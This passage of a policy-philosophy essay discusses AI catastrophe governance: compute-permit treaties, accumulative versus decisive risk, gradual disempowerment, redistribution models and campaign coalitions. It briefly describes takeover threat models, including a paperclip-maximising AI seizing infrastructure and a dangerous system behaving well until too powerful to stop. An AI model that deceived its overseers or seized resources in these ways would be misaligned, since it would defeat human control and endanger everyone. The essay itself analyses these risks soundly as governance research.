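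Kniess adds that strong integrationism often provides no way to judge whether a particular policy is just. Nearly any trade rule could belong to some set of arrangements with the right overall result, and the global political process that Caney would use to choose among them may never exist. Internalism, by contrast, provides a standard for just trade but no way to decide whether to pursue it when doing so would set back justice elsewhere.

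One can hold separate principles for separate domains and still care about poverty. This does little to help climate isolationists, however, because Kniess doubts that climate change is a single domain. Some claims of climate justice concern a shared atmosphere, while others concern past harms or fair representation. Catastrophic AI risk has the same problem. International trade has members, rules and arguably a purpose, while a catastrophe has none of these. A licensing system for frontier training might eventually have them, and internalists could then ask what would make that system fair.

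### A treaty on training permits

A hypothetical treaty among three countries caps the computing power that developers may use to train frontier models at 1,000 permits a year. Country A is rich and home to all the leading developers. Country B is middle-income. Country C is poor and has no large data centres. Equal shares per person would give each country one permit per million people.

| Country | People | Equal shares | After trade at $80 million a permit |
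|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 permits | 600 permits, having paid $40 billion |
| B | 300 million | 300 permits | 300 permits |
| C | 600 million | 600 permits | 100 permits, plus $40 billion |

If the treaty banned trade, C's permits would go unused, which is McLaughlin's point about countries without industry. That could leave up to 60% of the cap unused without helping anyone in C. Trade solves that problem, but the amount C receives then depends on the permit price rather than on its people's needs.

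An integrationist would start with people's needs. Suppose that bringing everyone in C up to a decent minimum, including clinics, electricity and access to good AI models for medicine and teaching, would cost $60 billion a year, and that A can afford it. The treaty could give A 600 permits and C 100, as long as A provided the $60 billion in money and services. It could also give C 750 permits and let it sell them all, which would raise the same sum. The integrationist has no principled reason to prefer either, so the governments would have to choose. If C grew richer, A could pay less, whereas under equal shares A would keep paying for as long as it wanted to buy permits.

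Caney's argument about substitutes applies well to AI. Most people in C want a diagnosis or a tutor and have no use for a training run, so access to A's models could replace a permit. The substitute would be imperfect, since A could cut off access in a quarrel and the models might work badly in C's languages. Running copies on computers in C would end the dependence, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the models from, which would matter if the models were dangerous. The ability to train models may also bring political power, and in that respect a permit is a little more like a vote than an emission right is.

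Under equal shares, C's government would own the permits and could refuse to sell them, while under the package deal it would have to rely on A's promise to pay. If A stopped paying, C would be left with 100 permits and no data centres. Someone who cared only about the poor might therefore prefer the isolationist division, at least if the treaty had no way to enforce A's promise.

The usual moral case for equal shares is weaker here than for the climate, because companies make computing power, whereas nobody made the atmosphere. A supporter could reply that the cap really divides the danger the world will tolerate, and that people in C have as strong a claim to the benefits of that danger as anyone else. But countries also endanger one another with laboratories and nuclear reactors, and it is unclear why they should equalise only this danger. Caney's list of other common resources raises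 the same difficulty.

McLaughlin's argument from past overuse is also weaker for AI, because last year's training runs do not use up this year's permits the way old emissions use up the carbon budget. A's past training would matter if it had made a stricter cap necessary, for instance by spreading techniques that let people do more harm with less computing power. Once the treaty was in force, any fixed division of permits, equal or not, would make it possible to tell who had exceeded their share.

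AI risk also differs from warming, which depends mostly on total emissions, whoever produces them. One enormous training run might be more dangerous than fifty small ones that together use the same number of permits, and a careless developer might be more dangerous than a careful one. The treaty would probably need to limit who could buy permits and how many they could use at once, so fairness alone could not determine how permits are divided.

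### Choosing the size of the cap

All of this assumes the figure of 1,000 permits, just as *Just Emissions* assumed the carbon budget. The argument from substitutes does not help much in choosing the figure. C can have fewer permits and more money, but the treaty cannot give C a looser cap and A a tighter one, because a global catastrophe would threaten both. Money also could not compensate the people a catastrophe killed. In this way, protection from global catastrophe is closer to the vote, the exception Caney allows, than to an emission permit. But the comparison with votes supports only equal protection, not any particular level of protection.

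This does not mean that governments should choose the cap in isolation. *Distributive Justice and Climate Change* treats the equivalent climate choice as a question of justice between the people whom warming would harm and those who would bear the cost of preventing it. Caney argues that the answer depends on a general theory of justice. Someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone have enough would choose a target that keeps both warming and climate policy from pushing people below that level. An egalitarian would also ask whether warming or climate policy widens inequality, and might want a stricter target.

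Suppose that halving the cap to 500 permits would halve the chance of a catastrophe but delay a treatment for a disease that mostly kills people in C. An isolationist would set the cap without considering the delay. Caney's reply to climate isolationists also applies here. He argues that we can't know whether leaving something out is worthwhile without comparing the gains and losses, and that this comparison requires a general theory of justice.

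This argument still gives isolationists considerable support. Caney accepts that justice has preconditions, such as a climate in which people can grow food, and people must survive to receive anything else they are entitled to. Most general theories would therefore give great weight to preventing extinction, and an integrationist might well support a strict cap. But tightening the cap is harder to justify when the remaining risk is small. Halving it from 1,000 permits could be worth years of delay in medicine, while halving it from 20 might barely reduce the risk and lead to just as many deaths in C. Governments could not tell these cases apart without counting those deaths.

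## Whether job loss, inequality and misuse feed catastrophe

Someone who judges catastrophic risk by its own moral standard might still want a catastrophe law to deal with jobs, if mass unemployment made a catastrophe more likely. People have proposed many causal links of this sort. Researchers have observed a few, others follow from the assumptions of a formal model, and many are conjectures that their proponents argue are plausible.

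### One blow or a slow weakening

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the chance that one abrupt, large-scale event causes it. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine takes over computers, factories and power plants to make more paperclips, and each one makes it harder to stop, regardless of how many people have jobs.

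An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms. AI might put people out of work, fill the news with false stories and expose household devices to criminals. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but each could leave society less able to cope with the next, until it collapses permanently after a shock that a stronger society would have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. The damage comes from many AI systems and spreads from one part of society to another, for instance from the labour market to politics.

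### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined scenario set in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly.

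In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate with efforts to restore order. AI systems fail in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

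Parts of the chain from lost jobs and deepfakes to a permanent collapse have already happened, but the full chain is conjecture. Kasirzadeh cites research on people in Uganda and Zimbabwe who censored themselves because of surveillance, and the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece. Engineers have observed failures spreading through power grids, and physicists have modelled how failures spread between interdependent networks. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the full chain is less plausible than the decisive route, and leaves computer simulations of it to future work.

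She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption now spreads worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered.

The scenario also leaves open where a government should intervene. Better defences for the power grids would have prevented this collapse at any level of unemployment. But a fragile society is vulnerable to many shocks, and no government can guard against all of them.

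Kasirzadeh recommends addressing the two kinds of risk at the same time but with different measures. For decisive risk, she proposes central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, including international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

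She also criticises treating social and existential risks as separate subjects, because harms that fall between the two can build up unnoticed. This leans towards integrated governance, but several specialised regulators with a duty to share data might be enough to address it. They would still need thresholds for how much accumulated harm is too much, which she leaves others to set.

### Why a slow danger may give no warning

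The philosopher Vredenburgh used the distinction to criticise a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which describes four ways humanity might survive AI. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, society might ban the research that would make it that powerful, powerful AI might share human values, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

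Vredenburgh objects that a technical limit on AI's power would not be enough, because fairly weak systems could still make a society fragile if people used them everywhere without safeguards. She mainly compares this to financial crises, which can happen without any single bank causing them. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble did not lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that the whole system could no longer absorb a shock.

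Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident is the likeliest way to get a ban on dangerous AI research. Vredenburgh agrees for decisive risks, but a system that is slowly becoming fragile may have no serious accidents until it is too late. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks have relied on since the financial crisis to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. An AI version might test whether a city could get through a week without electricity if a fifth of its workers had recently lost their jobs and few people trusted official announcements, though nobody yet knows how to run such a test well.

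She also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. Roughly, under this principle governments should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose it applies whenever a decision adds at least 1% to the chance of catastrophe, and that each of 50 new AI systems adds 0.1%. No single decision reaches the threshold, although together they add about 5%. The principle does not specify whether officials should assess one system or all 50. A law that requires a separate report on each new frontier model, as SB 53 does, could have the same weakness.

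Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already allows for slow risks. If weak AI systems led to human extinction over several hundred years, the researchers would not say that a technical limit had saved humanity. That keeps the model consistent, but it also means nobody can tell whether AI has stopped at a safe level without knowing how society will use it.

They agree that the precautionary principle is hard to apply in politics, partly because a ban in Europe would not stop development in the United States or China. But they think it would in principle require a ban at some point, because the total risk eventually crosses any threshold. Each year of development also makes later bans harder, because AI becomes more embedded in the economy, and officials should count that effect among that year's risks. This answers the question of scope well, but it requires someone to keep a running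 total of the risk.

Vredenburgh raises another possibility, in which AI takes so many resources that people survive with unacceptably low wellbeing. She would count this as an existential threat. In this case, extreme inequality between AI and humans would itself be the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this outcome is likely. They ask why AI systems that wanted human resources badly enough to leave people at subsistence would stop there.

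### Links that start with competition

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, describes more specific links. In one example, a company racing against rivals spends less on information security, and someone steals its model and uses it to do harm. In another, researchers under pressure mistake work that makes AI more capable for work that makes it safer, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. An arms race could also fill armies with autonomous weapons, which would make any later loss of control deadlier. The paper offers these as illustrations, and each complete chain of events is conjecture.

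All three chains begin with competition between companies or countries. A job guarantee would not interrupt any of them, while a security standard for every developer might interrupt the first. The chains are good reasons for a catastrophe law to deal with competition and theft, but there is little reason in them for it to deal with employment.

The paper also links other existing social problems to catastrophe. Inequalities of power could become permanent, disinformation could destroy people's shared sense of what is true, cyberattacks could start wars, and automation could leave people unable to run the systems they depend on. These outcomes are again conjecture. The authors conclude that policy should not aim solely at existential risk, because neglecting ongoing harms can make them seem normal and let society drift into danger.

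### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop the worry about automation. They argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI could fill these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes. No machine would have to seize power. Companies would hand over one decision after another because rivals that did so earned more, and the people who objected would have less and less money and influence to resist with.

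In this account, job loss is the main way people lose control, whereas in the 2040 scenario it is one weakness among many. A regulator who tested each model for dangerous behaviour might never find anything wrong.

The argument as a whole is conjecture. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Myerson (2026) raises the related concern that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions, and he describes all current predictions about AI's disruptive effects on society as "informed speculation". There is some evidence for the argument's early steps. The UN panel's figures on young American workers are mixed evidence of displacement, and a study of European regions found that AI development lowers labour's share of income. Neither result shows that governments have become less responsive.

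*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), which cites both that regional study and Kulveit's paper, provides something closer to a model. It describes an economy in which AI systems control their own earnings and buy machines with them. Even if the AI systems respect human property, their part of the economy grows faster, and the share of machines that humans own falls toward zero. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it doesn't show that they are realistic.

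They add that inequality among humans might fall during this process, after an initial rise, because the stagnating human economy would again rely on human work. A government that tracked only the gap between rich and poor could conclude that things were improving while people as a group were losing nearly everything. Ordinary measures of inequality may therefore be a poor guide to gradual disempowerment, even if it is a serious danger.

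### What the redistribution models leave out

Most of the paper by Growiec and colleagues concerns policies for sharing AI's gains. Their framework treats output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)),

where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work, and G combines human work with AI into the total thinking that production needs. Machines are useless without thinking to direct them, and thinking produces nothing without machines.

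As long as AI cannot do every essential task, human work remains scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once it can, people become replaceable and machines become the bottleneck, so the share of income going to the machines' owners approaches 100%. AI software doesn't keep a large share in the long run either, because developers can copy it onto any available computer. Ownership is very unequal. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public stocks more than 0.9.

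The model's results therefore support policies that share the income from machines. A universal basic income reduces inequality, as measured in the paper, only if the right people, such as the owners of capital, pay for it. Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a share of the capital itself, which they could not sell. A tax on the use of AI models might help at first, but it would matter less as AI software's share of income fell.

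The paper also discusses political obstacles. Capital owners could move their wealth abroad unless governments cooperated, and they would have an incentive to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than profits. The paper surveys related work from 2026, including Korinek and Lockwood's proposal for broad ownership of AI companies as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop.

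The framework does not specify people's preferences, the structure of markets or what inequality causes, and its policy analysis assumes that humanity avoids an AI takeover. It has no term for unrest, compliance with safety rules or the probability of a catastrophe. The framework can help a government choose between a capital tax and a token tax, but not work out whether either would make a disaster less likely.

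### Separate problems, separate tools

An isolationist can accept that accumulative risk exists and still think that most catastrophic risk is decisive. Full employment would not make a system its developer cannot control any safer, and unemployment benefits would not help a laboratory detect an engineered virus. Someone who assigned 95% of the risk to events like these would expect labour policy to have little effect on total catastrophic risk, however much it helped workers.

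Even if job loss adds to catastrophic risk, it may need its own remedy. The economist Jan Tinbergen argued that a government with several independent goals generally needs at least as many policy instruments. A single instrument used for two goals will often serve one badly.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such an instrument in 2026, a public stake in large AI companies. He wrote that his bill would share the companies' gains with the public and let the federal government block decisions that could harm Americans (Fortune, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) recommends separating the two goals and sharing the gains through taxes. It cites Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. Those stakes don't seem to have made the companies greener, and the article argues that Norway's dependence on the companies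 has held back climate action.

If that account is right, the link has been observed, though in another industry, and it counts against the integrationist's case. A government that paid household dividends out of AI profits would have a reason to let a risky training run continue. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, also distinguishes forms of public ownership that redistribute gains from those that strengthen oversight.

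In *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button* (AI Frontiers, autumn 2026), Yonathan Arbel thinks nationalising AI would do more harm than good. Arbel favours separate, narrower powers, such as taxation and a right to pause AI, to deal with problems from inequality to catastrophic risk. A government with both powers could tax a safe but very profitable company without pausing it, or pause a dangerous one that had no profits to tax.

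Separate powers would not fully remove the conflict of interest, because a government that relied on taxes from AI would still lose revenue whenever it ordered a pause. Giving the decision to an official with no responsibility for the budget might help. Tinbergen's argument also concerns the number of instruments, and does not mean that a government should set each one in isolation. If unemployment affects how well a safety rule works, the rule's designers need to know about it.

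### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage and has a 2% chance of happening, for an expected loss of 20 units. A safety rule would cut the chance to 1% if developers complied fully, which is worth 10 units. AI is also causing job losses worth 20 units. Job losses above 15 units lead to unrest, which disrupts enforcement, so the rule cuts the chance only to 1.5% and is worth 5 units. A transfer to displaced workers would cost 12 units and reduce the job losses from 20 units to 10.

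A labour ministry that considered only jobs would reject the transfer, because it costs 12 units and prevents losses of 10. But by preventing the unrest, the transfer also makes the safety rule worth 5 units more, so its net benefit is 3 units when jobs and safety are considered together.

A narrow law containing only the safety rule is therefore worth 5, and a package containing both measures is worth 8. Suppose the legislature will vote on only one of them, and the narrow law has a 50% chance of passing. The narrow law's expected value is then 2.5, so the package is better if it has more than a 31.25% chance of passing (2.5 ÷ 8).

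If unrest has no effect on enforcement, the safety rule is worth 10 whatever happens to jobs, and the transfer loses 2.

| | Unrest weakens the rule | Unrest has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow law | 5 | 10 |
| Package | 8 | 8 |
| What the transfer adds to the narrow law | 3 | −2 |
| Chance of passing the package needs | more than 31.25% | more than 62.5% |

If job loss, inequality and misuse do not contribute to catastrophic risk, there is no case for designing the measures together. A campaigner might still prefer a package for reasons of political strategy, if it were much more likely to pass than separate measures.

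In reality, nobody would be sure that unrest weakens the rule. In this example, the transfer is worth adding if the chance that it does is above 40%. But if the government could keep enforcement going during the unrest by hiring extra inspectors for less than 2 units, the narrow law with more inspectors would be better than the package.

In the example, a unit lost by a displaced worker has the same weight as a unit paid by a taxpayer. Many people would give the worker's loss more weight. If that weight were more than 1.2 times the taxpayer's, the transfer would be worthwhile even if it did nothing for safety, and the legislature could pass it as a separate law.

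The worse a catastrophe would be, the more even a doubtful link matters. If the loss were 100,000 units, preventing the unrest would be worth 500, and the transfer would be worthwhile if there were more than a 0.4% chance that the link was real. This is a problem for isolationists who emphasise how terrible a catastrophe would be. But housing, schools and many other things could also affect unrest, and a law could not cover them all.

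Job loss might also reduce catastrophic risk. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred treat unemployment as a risk multiplier, but they also think anger about automation could build support for a ban on more capable AI. If unrest were equally likely to strengthen or weaken safety rules, and by the same amount, the effects would cancel out and the transfer would lose 2 again. Researchers could begin to find out which effect is larger by checking whether, after mass layoffs in other industries, companies followed safety rules less carefully or legislatures made the rules stricter.

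## Single-issue campaigns and broad coalitions

Someone who thinks job losses don't affect the chance of an AI catastrophe might still want angry workers in the campaign to prevent one, because there could be many of them and they vote. Campaigners have combined AI catastrophe with other concerns in three ways, and people often treat an argument for one as support for the others.

A coalition can unite people behind one demand even if they have different reasons for supporting it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists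 Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. According to CBS News, the preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction. In signatories' comments collected in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites the chance of human extinction.

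A coalition can also campaign on many demands at once. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes a similar ban, but also calls for broadly shared prosperity, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for some executives. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles, which the coalition drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans.

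The third is a law with many parts. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on product safety, job displacement, the sharing of AI wealth, electricity bills, the climate and union jobs.

In a simple model, extra reasons to join enlarge a coalition and extra demands shrink it. Suppose there are ten reasons to support a ban, and each persuades 10% of people independently of the others. Then about 65% of people have at least one reason to join (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Now suppose the coalition has ten demands, and members must accept them all. If 90% of people can accept each demand, independently of the others, only about 35% can join (0.9¹⁰). Real opinions cluster, which weakens both effects. The model also leaves out people who would join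 only if their own demand were included, and campaigners disagree about how many such people there are.

### Nothing packaged with survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page that accompanies the book, they reject calls to adopt a simpler anti-AI message that also opposes AI art and robotic weapons. They want to work with people who disagree about art, drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools. They urge anyone who cares about those issues to work on them, but not to make agreement about them a condition of cooperating on superintelligence. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war while each considered the other a terrible threat.

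Yudkowsky and Soares want a broad coalition, so they limit its demands. Their argument counts against a coalition with many demands, but not against telling truck drivers that a ban might also protect their jobs, provided that this is true and the drivers don't have to agree about anything else.

They predict that a coalition with a long list of issues won't survive. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is some evidence against this, since Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, endorsed both it and the earlier statement. But endorsing it required little compromise. One of its principles is that people should share broadly in AI's benefits, but it doesn't mention a tax, which Bannon and Rice might have disagreed about. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, supported the declaration's "spirit" and added eight policies of its own, including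 stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. The declaration already contains 33 demands, so the coalition will find it hard to refuse these eight.

People may also leave a coalition because of who else is in it, even if it makes few demands. In September 2026, Sanders and two union leaders shared a platform with Bannon at an event called the Pro-Human Assembly, and the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) denounced this as joining hands with the fascist right. Most campaigns would not be hurt by losing the site's support, but more moderate people on both sides could also object to their allies.

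### Politics the goal requires

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, asks for more restraint than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Its author imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and posts about zoning reform between appearances before Congress. Her views on zoning may be correct, but the posts would make people begin to wonder how real the asteroid was.

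The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which the goal itself requires, from "hobby politics". It counts licensing, treaties and rules on computing power as load-bearing, and an advocate's opinions on immigration or the Middle East as a hobby that uses up the whole movement's credibility. It recommends that safety organisations take no position on anything else, that prominent advocates keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties. Otherwise AI safety could become one party's cause, as climate policy did in the United States.

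Most of the essay's examples of hobby politics are easy cases because they have nothing to do with AI. Help for displaced workers is harder to classify. If unemployment would weaken the enforcement of safety rules, the rules need such help to work. If a ban cannot pass without legislators who depend on union support, the help is needed to pass the ban, even if it does nothing about the danger. The essay's test is useful, but applying it to jobs or deepfakes requires answering one of these factual questions first.

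A commenter objected that safety advocates had suffered from being "allergic to the left". The commenter thought people more suspicious of the profit motive would have opposed the AI companies instead of going to work for them. Another participant replied that much of the left believes AI is a scam, so the two groups disagree about the basic premise.

In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) argues from the left that the danger is serious, but describes many who disagree. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna try to debunk existential risk in their book *The AI Con*, and the socialist author Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Phillips answers that the story of the boy who cried wolf ends with a real wolf. This disagreement is a problem even for a coalition with one demand. Fear of unemployment may be a reason to support a ban on superintelligence,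 but people who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little reason to campaign for one.

### Why a popular movement might drift

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that advocates should not try to build a mass movement. He thought complicated arguments about loss of control would not bring large numbers of people out to protest, so a movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and on a general dislike of technology companies.

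He expected those motives to take over, partly because useful safety policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which was released in 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. Experts can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but members of a movement often see a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Nobody can see the chance of extinction fall, so leaders would struggle to justify a change of course, and members would turn to causes with clearer results. Politicians could then satisfy a general wish for AI regulation with laws that did little for safety.

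Leicht also worried that existing work would suffer if safety funders paid to create a movement. Popular opposition had recently helped defeat a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and it was influential because it looked spontaneous. Officials could dismiss all public concern as manufactured if funders were behind the movement. They could also blame respectable policy organisations for the behaviour of the wildest protesters.

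His warning about drift is an objection to combining motives, so it also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's coalition. They have a partial answer. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Britain's departure from the European Union, which united people who wanted it for very different reasons. The following month, the statement on superintelligence proposed such a goal, a ban. A ban won't go out of date as fast as a computing threshold, although inspectors would need thresholds to enforce it, and those would have to change.

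Leicht preferred a variety of small organisations, each representing one group on one issue. He took Encode, a youth organisation that had worked on laws against sexual images of children, as a model. Others might represent artists on copyright or workers on automation. The organisations can support one another in a given fight without adopting one another's demands.

### Parents, neighbours and employees

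In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), several organisers argue that the single-issue approach has already failed ("normies" are ordinary people outside the field). A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but wants campaigners to take "side roads", approaching people through their other worries about AI. Transformer gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data center behind the local school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another is thinking of leaving college for a construction job. Appealing to worries like these gives people more reasons to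 support a campaign, and the campaign could do it without changing its demand.

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, wants something more like an exchange. He argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins constituencies that "can lend their power together". A union that helped to win a ban would probably expect help with a bill on layoffs, so McCoy's approach leads towards a coalition with many demands. He thinks Congress will legislate on AI either way, and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. Some groups have begun to act on this idea. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, though the force of that threat depends on how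 many voters support it.

Leicht objects that in this kind of coalition, existential risk would become one item in an "omnicause" and drop out of whatever legislation passed. The organisers answer that without a coalition it may never get into legislation. Both fears are reasonable. Survey experiments can test only part of the dispute, because legislators decide what to drop from a bill.

A broad coalition can sometimes keep a single aim. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, said the group welcomes people with any concern about AI if they accept its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers, a researcher on social movements, said in the same article that the climate movement's mix of groups works because they all want to limit warming. She was unsure whether the groups worried about AI could agree on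 one aim. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, feared that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, safety advocates would be outnumbered by people who misunderstood the problem. He cited the dispute over data centers' water use as an example.

### One set of companies

Another argument for combining the issues is that all the harms have the same source. McCoy describes lost jobs, surveillance and data centers as symptoms, and the disease as a few unaccountable investors and executives who are gathering enormous power. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI is a crude imitation of thought or a superintelligence, because in either case the same companies would be imposing the risk on everyone else without consent.

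*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 post, builds a strategy on this shared worry about power. It cites the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, whose members include a university's effective altruism group, a Democratic student group and two unions of about 1,000 members each. The coalition has several motives but something close to a single demand, a treaty between two governments. The post also argues that moderation doesn't work, because AI companies opposed even California's fairly light SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. But the governor signed SB 53 the next year, which suggests that a narrow, moderate bill can pass on a second attempt.

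A common opponent can hold a campaign together, but it is much less help in deciding what the campaign should ask for. If a factory poisons a river and underpays its staff, the same owner causes both problems, but the town needs a water inspector for one and a wage law for the other. Many AI harms also have other sources, since scammers can use models that anyone can download, and employers decide whether to lay people off.

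A broad coalition's demands can conflict. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* opposes both AI monopolies and a race to superintelligence. Breaking up a dominant developer would reduce its political power but might create several rivals with more reason to hurry. People who agreed only that the companies were too powerful would have no shared way to resolve this conflict.

### Using anger about automation

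In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose using job loss much more deliberately. They doubt Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's suggestion that accidents will lead to a ban on dangerous research. A company can describe a small accident as a technical fault, and a very large accident may come too late. There might also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

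They think mass unemployment is harder to explain away. Their proposed route to a ban has four steps.

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can retrain, and some give up retraining because they expect AI to take the next job too.
2. The speed of the change leads workers to see themselves as victims of the same shock.
3. Unions, and perhaps small businesses that AI also threatens, demand limits and coordinate across borders.
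4. Governments freeze AI at a level where it cannot take many more jobs, which incidentally protects humanity from more powerful systems.

The plan depends on rapid automation. If automation were gradual, new jobs would appear, governments would calm discontent with small concessions, and unemployed people might blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that, in the short run, advocates may have reason to support faster automation and to oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on the use of AI, and a universal basic income.

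They concede that this could make a catastrophe more likely in three ways. The danger from misuse depends on how available the technology is and how many skilled people are willing to use it for harm, and unemployment among educated people could increase the number who are willing. Economic distress could also bring authoritarian governments to power, making the cooperation needed for a ban less likely. Instability could raise international tension, and with it the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

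Slowing automation would avoid these dangers, but Sterri and Skjelbred think it would be hard to build a coalition for that before workers felt threatened. They also worry about a ban on using AI that still allows research. Investors could keep funding stronger models while they worked to overturn the ban. If they succeeded, companies would release those models all at once, with less experience of how they behaved, and the shock to employment would be larger.

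They accept that the strategy is at least "ethically dubious", but think it is better than exploiting accidents. Society generally lets companies replace workers with machines, they argue, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. This defence doesn't fit the plan very well, because the plan is meant to stop automation partway. Workers who had already lost their jobs might never see the long-run benefits that were supposed to justify their losses. These workers could gain from a lower risk of extinction, but nobody would have asked them whether they were willing to lose their jobs for it.

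Unions are unlikely to trust people who encouraged the layoffs. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some advocates speed up automation while others organise the backlash. They admit that this strategy might be self-defeating if the public learned of it, which could now happen because they have published it in a journal.

Another objection is that dangerous AI could arrive before mass unemployment, since developing a model is often easier than fitting it into the economy. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors want profitable products along the way, so automation should spread first. The backlash also might not require very high unemployment. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht discusses how even a small amount of AI-driven unemployment could upend national politics, especially if it hit junior office workers. Sterri and Skjelbred add that a labour-led freeze could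 stall safety research, unless unions learned to distinguish it from research that makes AI more capable.

The paper's plan combines only motives. It would use workers' anger to campaign for a ban on frontier research. It also requires campaigners to resist, at least at first, the measures a broader law would include. The paper therefore does not support a bill covering both jobs and catastrophe.

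### Can unrest produce a lasting, global ban?

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents, only making good use of those that happen. They also know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who fought new machinery in the nineteenth century, lost. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law partly inspired by worries about automation, but its petrol stations don't face foreign competition. A temporary ban would satisfy Sterri and Skjelbred if it gave researchers time to make AI safe, so the lack of precedent for a permanent one may matter less than it seems.

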